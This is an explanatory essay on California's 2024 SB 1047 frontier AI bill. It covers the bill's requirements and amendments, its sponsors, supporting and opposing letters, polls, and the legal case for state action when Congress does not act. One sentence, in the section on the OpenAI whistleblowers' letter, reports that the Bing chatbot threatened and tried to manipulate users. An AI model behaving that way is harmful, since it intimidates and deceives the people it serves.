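# AI safety advocates and state frontier AI bills: the case for acting when Congress does not

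## SB 1047 and the groups that sponsored it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that train such models to test them for catastrophic dangers and put safeguards in place, and made the companies legally liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three advocacy groups campaigned for it from the start: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action. They argued, among other things, that California should regulate these models because Congress was not going to, and advocates have continued to make this argument since the veto.

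A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law applies to it. Lawmakers have therefore mostly used the amount of computing power that goes into training a model as a rough proxy for its capability, since models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

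Federal law can preempt, or displace, any state law on frontier AI. Under its own terms, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who carried the bill, told a committee in April 2024 that Congress could step in "at any moment in time", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

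Wiener was the bill's author, which in California means the legislator who carries it. A sponsor there is an outside group that promotes a bill and works on it with the author, whereas in Congress a sponsor is a legislator. California bills routinely have sponsors. At the same April hearing, a regional air-quality agency appeared as sponsor of a bill on replacing gas appliances, and the state Attorney General's office appeared as co-sponsor of one on medical debt.

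### What the final text required

The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. Another company could also take on the bill's duties if it fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a model over the 10^26 threshold would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed.

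SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Harm did not count if the model only gave out information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

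SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the company would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could demand the full one. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, get a yearly outside audit.

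The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, a point often missed in the argument about "kill switches". A developer that freely released a model did not have to be able to shut down copies other people had downloaded.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages or an injunction. A developer could face a civil penalty for a safety violation only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model right at the threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

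The bill protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill because it also covered models below the threshold and dangers that involved no illegal conduct. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* traces the broader wording to an Assembly committee's recommendation in June 2024, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google complained that whistleblower law mainly protected reports of illegal conduct.

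### What the August amendments took out

Earlier drafts were much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes the April version of the bill. That version would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it decided that it could, it would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would also have issued safety guidance.

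Amendments in August removed the division and the perjury clause. Developers would instead send the Attorney General an ordinary statement of compliance, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. Anthropic, the San Francisco AI company, had asked for both changes in a letter offering support if the legislature amended the bill. It had also asked for narrower enforcement before any harm occurs and for the removal of a section requiring cloud companies to check the identity of very large customers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The limits on civil penalties largely met the request for narrower enforcement, but the customer checks stayed in the bill.

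The standard of care had also weakened since June. The developer's protocol now had to show how the company would take "reasonable care", rather than provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk. One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026.

### Three sponsors with different reasons

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organization. In 2023 the Center organized a public statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Action Fund focused on catastrophic risks from AI, which were also the core of the bill.

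Encode Justice spoke for young people. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose and was 19 when she testified for SB 1047. She said social media had left her peers addicted to screens and argued that society was about to repeat the mistake with a more powerful technology.

Economic Security California Action worked on economic policy before it backed the bill. In its letter to the Senate committee, it focused on market power, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud computing and the large models that smaller firms need. When the Assembly passed the bill, the group's director, Teri Olle, welcomed the vote in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). She attacked Big Tech's profits and praised CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but did not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

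CalCompute seems to have been Economic Security California Action's idea, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog relies on anonymous supporters for its account of the campaign and guesses that "some kind of deal" merged two wish lists into one bill. If there was a deal, the group fared worse than the other side. Early drafts would have required the state to build CalCompute and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. The final text has no pricing rules and only calls for a consortium to draw up a plan for CalCompute once the legislature provides funding. The group continued to back the bill after these changes.

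### What the sponsors did

Wiener had published an outline, a "bill of intent", in September 2023. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, later said on a podcast that Wiener then asked the sponsors for help developing it. The Action Fund existed partly because of such requests, since the Center wanted a body that could do more direct policy work than a charity can.

At the bill's first hearing, on 2 April 2024, the main witnesses in support were Revanur and Calvin, who each had two minutes. The chair cut Calvin short when he ran over. Revanur told the senators that "as Congress stalls, the moral responsibility of AI oversight falls on California". Olle gave only her name and her group's position, which is all the rules allow after the first two witnesses.

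The sponsors spent much of the summer recruiting supporters. Those on file for the April hearing were mostly AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, and small technology firms. The only union was a district council of Iron Workers. By the end of September the sponsors also listed the service employees' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labor federation and the National Organization for Women, along with professors and AI company employees who had written letters. They counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month. The list and the count come from the campaign's own joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In it, the sponsors also offered journalists interviews with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, former OpenAI staff and the actor Mark Ruffalo,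 through an address at the Center for AI Safety.

Encode recruited over a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, according to the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes. Ball thought that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them did not believe in it, and that a general dislike of AI united them.

### The charge of a small network

Critics said a few donors and one organization were behind the coalition. Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism (EA), funded the Center for AI Safety. EA is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and some of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, adds that the Center had received millions from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Garry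 Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of the bill's backers.

The more personal accusation concerned Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, and that a law requiring tests and audits might bring it customers. Gorrell, writing in Pirate Wires, an online publication hostile to the bill, also asserted that the Action Fund had written SB 1047 "in all but name" and that Hendrycks was apparently closely involved.

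The evidence that Hendrycks personally wrote the bill is thin. Gorrell had Calvin's podcast remarks, a detailed online thread in which Hendrycks defended the bill's provisions, and Hendrycks's testimony to an Assembly committee on 2 July. All of it is what one would expect from the head of a sponsoring organization, and none of it shows him drafting. Calvin said the sponsors gave "technical advising" while Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. Calvin is an interested witness, but he knew the process first-hand. It is fair to say that the Action Fund helped shape the text. Quach's description of Hendrycks as one of the bill's chief backers is better supported than the claim that he wrote it.

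Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like those an accounting firm does, which check whether a company did what it said it did, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Gorrell correctly answered that Gray Swan could still sell the testing tools such audits would use. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks later gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company to end the argument. He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on safety. That role is harder to cite as evidence of self-interest, since xAI was building its own frontier models and stood to be regulated under the bill.

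The charge about the network fits the Center for AI Safety and many of the groups on the April list well enough, but it does not explain the support of Economic Security California Action, which opposed concentrated corporate power, or of the unions that joined over the summer.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The votes below come from the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

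| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
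| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Wiener's office announced the Assembly result as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and that figure still circulates. The discrepancy is less interesting than the growth in Senate opposition, from one vote against the strict version in May to nine against the softened one in August. Between those votes, Google, Meta and more than 130 start-up founders wrote to lawmakers against the bill, so the concessions did not win over its opponents.

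Newsom's main objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost rather than by use. A law aimed only at the most expensive models, he wrote, "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Similar complaints had come up at the first hearing, in April. The witness for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told senators to regulate harmful applications rather than model developers, and the committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, worried that the computing threshold would soon be out of date. Wiener's side partly addressed Umberg's concern by letting a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million floor stayed, so dangerous models that cost less would still have been exempt.

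Supporters thought the objection missed the point, because a rule about applications would have to be enforced against any terrorists who adapted a powerful model to their own ends. Astral Codex Ten doubted that terrorists would comply with California regulations. Wiener complained that the governor's office had raised its criticisms only after the time for amendments had passed, though he was glad Newsom accepted that California had a role.

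The hearings, drafts and votes make it fairly clear who did what for SB 1047, but not whether the bill was wise. That depends on how dangerous the models above and below the $100 million threshold turn out to be, and on what developers would have done differently if the bill had become law.

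## The letters from professors and AI company employees, and the polls

SB 1047 targeted models more powerful than any that existed at the time, so its supporters had no dangerous model to show lawmakers. They relied instead on letters from researchers and AI company employees, and on polls of voters.

### Four professors

On 7 August 2024, four professors wrote to Governor Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly leader Robert Rivas. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had written the standard textbook on AI. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard and founded Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licenses.

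Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing system and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train or release a model. Companies would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable (liable however careful they had been) for a catastrophe. The professors warned of models that could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and of AI agents that act without human direction. They thought some of these dangers could emerge within years rather than decades.

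All of this was expert judgment. The professors cited no experiments, gave no probabilities and admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. Their standing is still a good reason to take the risks seriously, particularly since Bengio and Hinton helped build the field they were warning about. It is a weaker reason to think this bill was the right response.

One of their arguments is poor. They wrote that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company would have had to pay for the tests, records and yearly audits whether or not the danger was real.

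They had a better answer to the claim that the bill would drive companies away. It applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving a headquarters would not help, and they thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. They added that large developers had already promised many of the same measures, that similar rules in Europe and China were stricter, and that hardly any start-ups could afford to spend $100 million on training a model. The point about training costs doesn't address the start-ups that build on larger companies' openly released models and worried that those companies would stop releasing them.

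A week later, Bengio (2024) addressed open models in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, noting that developers would not have to shut down copies outside their control. As an example of what can go wrong, he cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography and that its developer could not take back. He conceded that compliance would take real work for much more advanced open models. Fortune, which published the piece, disclosed that Senator Wiener's office had facilitated it, so it was partly a product of the campaign.

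The professors had warned lawmakers not to strike out the bill's basic measures, which they called the "bare minimum." Later that month the legislature removed the planned state office and the perjury clause and narrowed the penalties. Hinton later signed another statement for the weakened bill, and the sponsors still listed Bengio as a supporter at the time of the veto, which suggests that both were willing to accept less.

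The four also argued that California had to act because Congress would not. Lessig is the only lawyer among them, and knowing how neural networks work does not qualify someone to judge what a state should regulate. Lessig told TIME that no place was better suited than California to take an early lead, because so many of the top AI firms were there. In early September, he joined a larger group of academics who backed the bill and called it a "solid step forward", while admitting that it did not address every risk.

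### Two former OpenAI employees

Unlike the professors, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo could speak about how a frontier developer behaved when no law constrained it. Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff. They wrote to the same three officials on 22 August, though the copy that the bill's campaign posted as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) is dated 23 August.

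They had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, explained, and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them safely and honestly. They made several specific accusations:

- OpenAI had demanded that they give up the right ever to criticize it, or lose vested equity worth millions of dollars.
- GPT-4, then its most advanced model, had gone into use in India too early, in violation of the company's internal safety procedures.
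- OpenAI had claimed strict security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.
- It had supplied technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which then threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
- Prominent safety researchers had left. One was Jan Leike, who said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The accusation about exit agreements is the one they could best support from their own experience. Most of their other accusations were already public, and they linked to news articles to support them. For the India claim, they linked to a New York Times article about OpenAI whistleblowers, so the claim may come from the same small circle of people. The Bing episode embarrassed both companies, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would mishandle a model that could help someone make a weapon.

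Saunders and Kokotajlo acknowledged that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe. They said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. That explanation is hard to test, but their case for the bill did not depend on it. If OpenAI broke its own safety rules when it was in a hurry, its voluntary promises were less reliable than they appeared, and there was more reason to make them enforceable.

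Saunders and Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI was opposing the bill in bad faith. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation, including before Congress. OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. It had also hinted at leaving Europe over the EU's AI Act and then stayed. The two contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes, some of which they disliked, and then concluded that the bill was probably worth having.

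These are fair grounds for suspicion, but a company can want regulation and oppose a particular state bill without contradicting itself. OpenAI more or less said so in a statement to TechCrunch, which *Disappointed but not surprised* reposts. The company said the two had misdescribed its position and that rules on frontier AI safety should be federal.

The pair took some risk by speaking out in this letter, but they had taken a larger one earlier, when they resigned. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had backed away from its exit terms after a public outcry, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

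### The employees' statement

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a much larger group of AI company employees endorsed it. Tech.co reported 113 signers, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported around 120, and the sponsors later claimed more than 120. More people probably signed after the first reports. Some signed anonymously, which makes the total harder for outsiders to check.

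The signers said that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. In the passages that Axios and Tech.co quoted, they took no position on whether a state or the federal government should make the rules. Although the bill they supported was a state bill, it would be a stretch to cite them as favoring state action in particular.

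The employees' testimony is most useful on feasibility. Opponents said the bill asked for the impossible, but the signers came from the companies that would have to do the testing. The signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI.

About a third of the 113 signers, 37 in all, worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to San Francisco Standard figures that Tech.co repeats. Their signatures count for more than the others because they were opposing their employers, publicly or privately. The rest were former employees or worked at companies that had not opposed the bill. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had endorsed it, so Olah and Keele risked much less. The 37 were a small fraction of their companies' staff.

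Hinton, Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed this statement. Overlapping groups signed the three documents, so adding up the signatures would count some people twice.

AI company employees have since appealed to the federal government in far greater numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Their request differs from what SB 1047 proposed, and SB 1047 was a state bill.

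### Researchers against the bill

Many well-qualified people opposed SB 1047. In early August, academics from seven University of California campuses, along with graduate students and postdocs at Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement opposing the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led the business coalition against the bill, published extracts. The signatories expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing open models, which university researchers depend on. They also called AI risk forecasting and the assessment of models' capabilities "unscientific".

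This directly challenged the four professors, who had offered no forecasting method. If nobody can reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, a law that requires companies to measure it may produce paperwork without making models much safer. Bengio answered that the bill would encourage research on AI safety, presumably including better tests. The two sides agreed more than they acknowledged about how immature the science was, but they disagreed about whether to legislate before it improved.

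Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published her objections in Fortune on 6 August. She argued that developers cannot foresee every use of a model and would hold back if the law punished them for failing to. She also feared that a "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models that might be shut down, but she overlooked the exemption for copies outside the developer's control. TIME noted that her start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. The funding is relevant, as Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was, but it does not refute her argument about open models.

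A second letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, had 228 listed signatures by mid-September. The signers included the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, who signed as a professor at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI also signed, so there were AI company employees on both sides. Most of the other signers were founders, investors, engineers and policy advocates. Anyone could add a name through a web form, and at least four people are listed twice.

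The signers said they favored "thoughtful regulation" but that this bill was not based on evidence and would stifle open-source development. They did not argue that California should leave the matter to Congress. Some of the bill's opponents backed a milder California bill on voluntary AI testing the following year, according to the California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, which suggests that they objected to the earlier bill's design.

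In one of the better comments under the letter, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that companies would have to guess what a court would accept as reasonable care. The safest guess, he argued, would be to copy everyone else, so safety practice would stop changing. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the start-up Nous Research, commented that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. That is at least one example of the departures that Saunders and Kokotajlo had called "contrived", although a move would not have exempted a company that still did business in the state.

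Comparing 228 signatures with 120 does not show what most AI researchers thought, because the signers in both cases were self-selected. They were also drawn from different groups. The employees' statement drew on a handful of companies, while anyone could sign the veto letter online.

### The polls

Polls at least avoid that problem, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. The sponsors' favorite figure, 77 percent, comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), for which the firm interviewed 800 likely voters by phone and online in May 2024. The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the survey.

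Interviewers told voters about a proposal that would require companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could cause a catastrophe, such as by disrupting the financial system, cutting off electricity or helping to make biological weapons, its developer would have to add reasonable safeguards or be held accountable by the Attorney General. The interviewers didn't mention costs or any argument against the proposal. Encode's Sunny Gandhi used the same three examples, almost word for word, in a statement on the veto, so the pollster in effect tested the campaign's own message.

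Supporters then overstated the result. In their release on the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action listed "77% of California voters" as members of the coalition behind SB 1047. In the poll, 77 percent of respondents had approved of a favorable three-sentence summary of the bill, more than three months before the legislature settled the final text.

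A second sponsor commissioned a national poll in September. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used nearly the same description and found 78 percent in support. When respondents were then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no option to be unsure, 80 percent chose "sign". Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) used the 80 percent figure in its headline.

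The California Chamber of Commerce paid for a poll that had the opposite result. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) first told voters that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. He then described SB 1047 as a law that would create an agency to decide how companies may develop AI, and that could expose small start-ups to tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". He also told voters that companies might leave the state, and gave them no argument for the bill.

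Wiener called this a push poll, meaning one designed to persuade people rather than learn what they think. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. She was partly right, since the bill still included a new state office at the time and the fines could be that large. But the fines would have applied to developers that spent over $100 million training a model, not to what most people would call small start-ups.

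The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, began polling Californians in July with questions that included arguments from both sides. That month, its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* found 59 percent in support. Critics still distrusted the questions, so in September AIPI wrote a new set with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. These questions had the fairest wording of the polls, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

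| Dates (2024) | Pollster | Sample | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | Favorable description | 77% | Not published |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely California voters | Hostile description | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Favorable description | 78% | 12% |
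| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Support among Californians thus ranged from 28 to 77 percent in under three months, far more variation than sampling error can explain. Most respondents were probably reacting to the paragraph they had just read. The joint poll's 62 percent is the best single estimate, because an opponent of the bill helped write the question. That is still a clear majority, though smaller than the sponsors claimed. Support was also less bipartisan when voters heard both sides. Among Republicans, 73 percent supported the proposal in the Binder poll, compared with 44 percent in the July toplines from AIPI (2024) and 53 percent in the joint poll.

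Two of the pollsters asked which level of government should act. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent of voters thought AI safety policy was "best addressed" at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The same voter could easily give both answers, preferring a federal law but accepting a state one if no federal law is coming. The four professors took that position, and later polling in Massachusetts is consistent with it. In July 2026, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reported that a majority of the state's voters wanted it to lead on AI safety standards rather than wait for other states or Washington.

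## The argument that a state may act when Congress does not

Many of SB 1047's supporters would have preferred a federal law. They backed a state bill because they saw a federal vacuum: no binding federal law covered the risks the bill addressed, and none seemed to be on its way. Different supporters supplied different parts of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A federal law would be best.
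2. Congress will not pass one in time.
3. Federal agencies cannot fill the gap without Congress.
4. States have authority over public safety, and California has used it before when Congress did not act.
5. Congress can override a state law later, so acting now forecloses nothing.

Both sides largely agreed that a federal law would be best. Bengio and colleagues wrote that strong AI rules would be federal "in a perfect world". Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that, in theory, catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level". In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) compared AI with earlier technologies such as aircraft, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They thought states were well placed to regulate many uses of AI, but that the case for a federal rule was strongest for model development. Developers sell much the same product everywhere,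 and the federal government has more of the relevant scientific and national security expertise.

### Congress and the federal agencies

On 7 August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, urged Wiener to put the bill aside, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Wiener (2024) argued against waiting for Congress in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He said it had debated data privacy for years without passing a law, and had no net neutrality law (a ban on internet providers favoring some traffic over other traffic).

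This was an exaggeration. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put tens of billions of dollars into making semiconductors, and Lofgren had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, credited the 2020 law with a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They also counted fifteen science committee hearings since 2019 focused on AI risks. But Wiener was right about binding rules, which are what matter here, because the framework was voluntary and none of this required a company to test a model.

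OpenAI (2024) pointed to bills in Congress that it had endorsed. One would have given congressional backing to the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the others dealt with research resources and education. Saunders and Kokotajlo, in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, called the existing and proposed federal measures "woefully inadequate" because they neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a model that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. That seems a fair description of the bills OpenAI named. But they overstated their case by adding that Congress had "explicitly said" it would not pass meaningful AI regulation. Some members may have said so, but others were trying to pass such regulation.

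Whether Congress would act in time also depends on how soon the danger arrives. Based on its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts, Anthropic thought serious misuse could come in as little as one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would move that fast. Someone who thought dangerous models were twenty years away could agree that Congress was gridlocked and still want California to wait. Lofgren mainly questioned the danger itself. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people.

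The four professors made the claim about federal agencies, citing the end of Chevron deference. Under this 1984 doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, about six weeks before the professors wrote. An agency that wanted to stretch an older statute to cover AI training would now have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one, not just a reasonable one.

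That made agencies' work harder, but it adds little to the argument. The larger obstacle was that Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI models for an agency to interpret. Congress could still explicitly give an agency that power, so the main problem is still congressional inaction.

A better reason to doubt the agencies was that much of their work depended on the president rather than on a statute, which a new president cannot repeal alone. OpenAI cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as one of the federal efforts already under way. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, approvingly describe how President Trump dismantled Biden's approach when he took office.

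### Does a state have the legal power?

Opponents of SB 1047 often conflated three objections: that California lacked the legal power to regulate frontier AI models, that it lacked the expertise, and that it would be unfair for one state to set rules that affect the whole country. A state could have the power without the expertise, or have both and still treat other states unfairly.

Supporters had a fairly strong argument that states have the legal power to act. States have general authority to protect health and safety without permission from Congress. Federal law prevails in a conflict, but without a federal rule there is nothing to preempt state law. Wiener noted that California had legislated on privacy, social media and net neutrality while Congress had not. This weakens OpenAI's comparison with the telephone and the internet, which it said were mainly regulated by the federal government.

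Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that the lack of a federal response to a national problem cannot permit states to act (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He argued that threats to national security put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority, and drew heavily on the Federalist Papers. This may be a good argument for Congress to pass a law, but it poorly describes how preemption currently works. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that, under Supreme Court precedent, even Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also sets up a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

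Newsom (2024) also rejected the idea that California had no role in national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote in his veto message, "especially absent federal action by Congress", provided it rested on evidence and science. He therefore accepted much of the federal vacuum argument and vetoed the bill for other reasons. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, though Newsom had not given that as his reason.

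One constitutional limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, applies even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, directly control transactions that take place wholly elsewhere, or impose a burden on interstate trade that clearly exceeds the local benefit. SB 1047 had the same rules for developers from every state, so challengers would have had to argue that it directly controlled transactions elsewhere or placed an excessive burden on interstate trade.

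In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (May 2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm is. *Material Regulation of Out-of-State Production Processes* (Zhu, 2023) reports that 99.9 percent of the affected hog farmers were outside California, while the state consumed about 13 percent of American pork. Producers complained that California was in effect regulating farms in other states, but the Court refused to treat such effects as enough to strike the law down.

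The justices disagreed about whether and how judges should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. In *Extraterritorial state statutes and the emerging horizontal separation of powers doctrine*, Dynar saw "something of a trail" in their opinions for future challengers to follow. Mason and Knoll (2024), in *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, say the rule against controlling conduct in other states is unclear in both justification and application.

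Courts in California have since been fairly favorable to the state. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the state require people to give up interests in out-of-state casinos as a condition of a state license. A month earlier, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, a district judge dismissed a similar challenge to climate disclosure laws that apply to companies doing business in the state. Opponents can point to a Minnesota law on drug prices that a different appeals court struck down because it reached sales outside Minnesota, a case cited in American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025). That ruling does not bind courts in California, and it was about prices, where the older limits on states are strongest.

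Frazier has the best argument for treating AI differently from pork. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer trains one model for everybody and cannot practically do a separate months-long training run for each of fifty states. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly argues that developers have few ways to limit the cost of state AI laws and that the burden on other states outweighs the local benefit.

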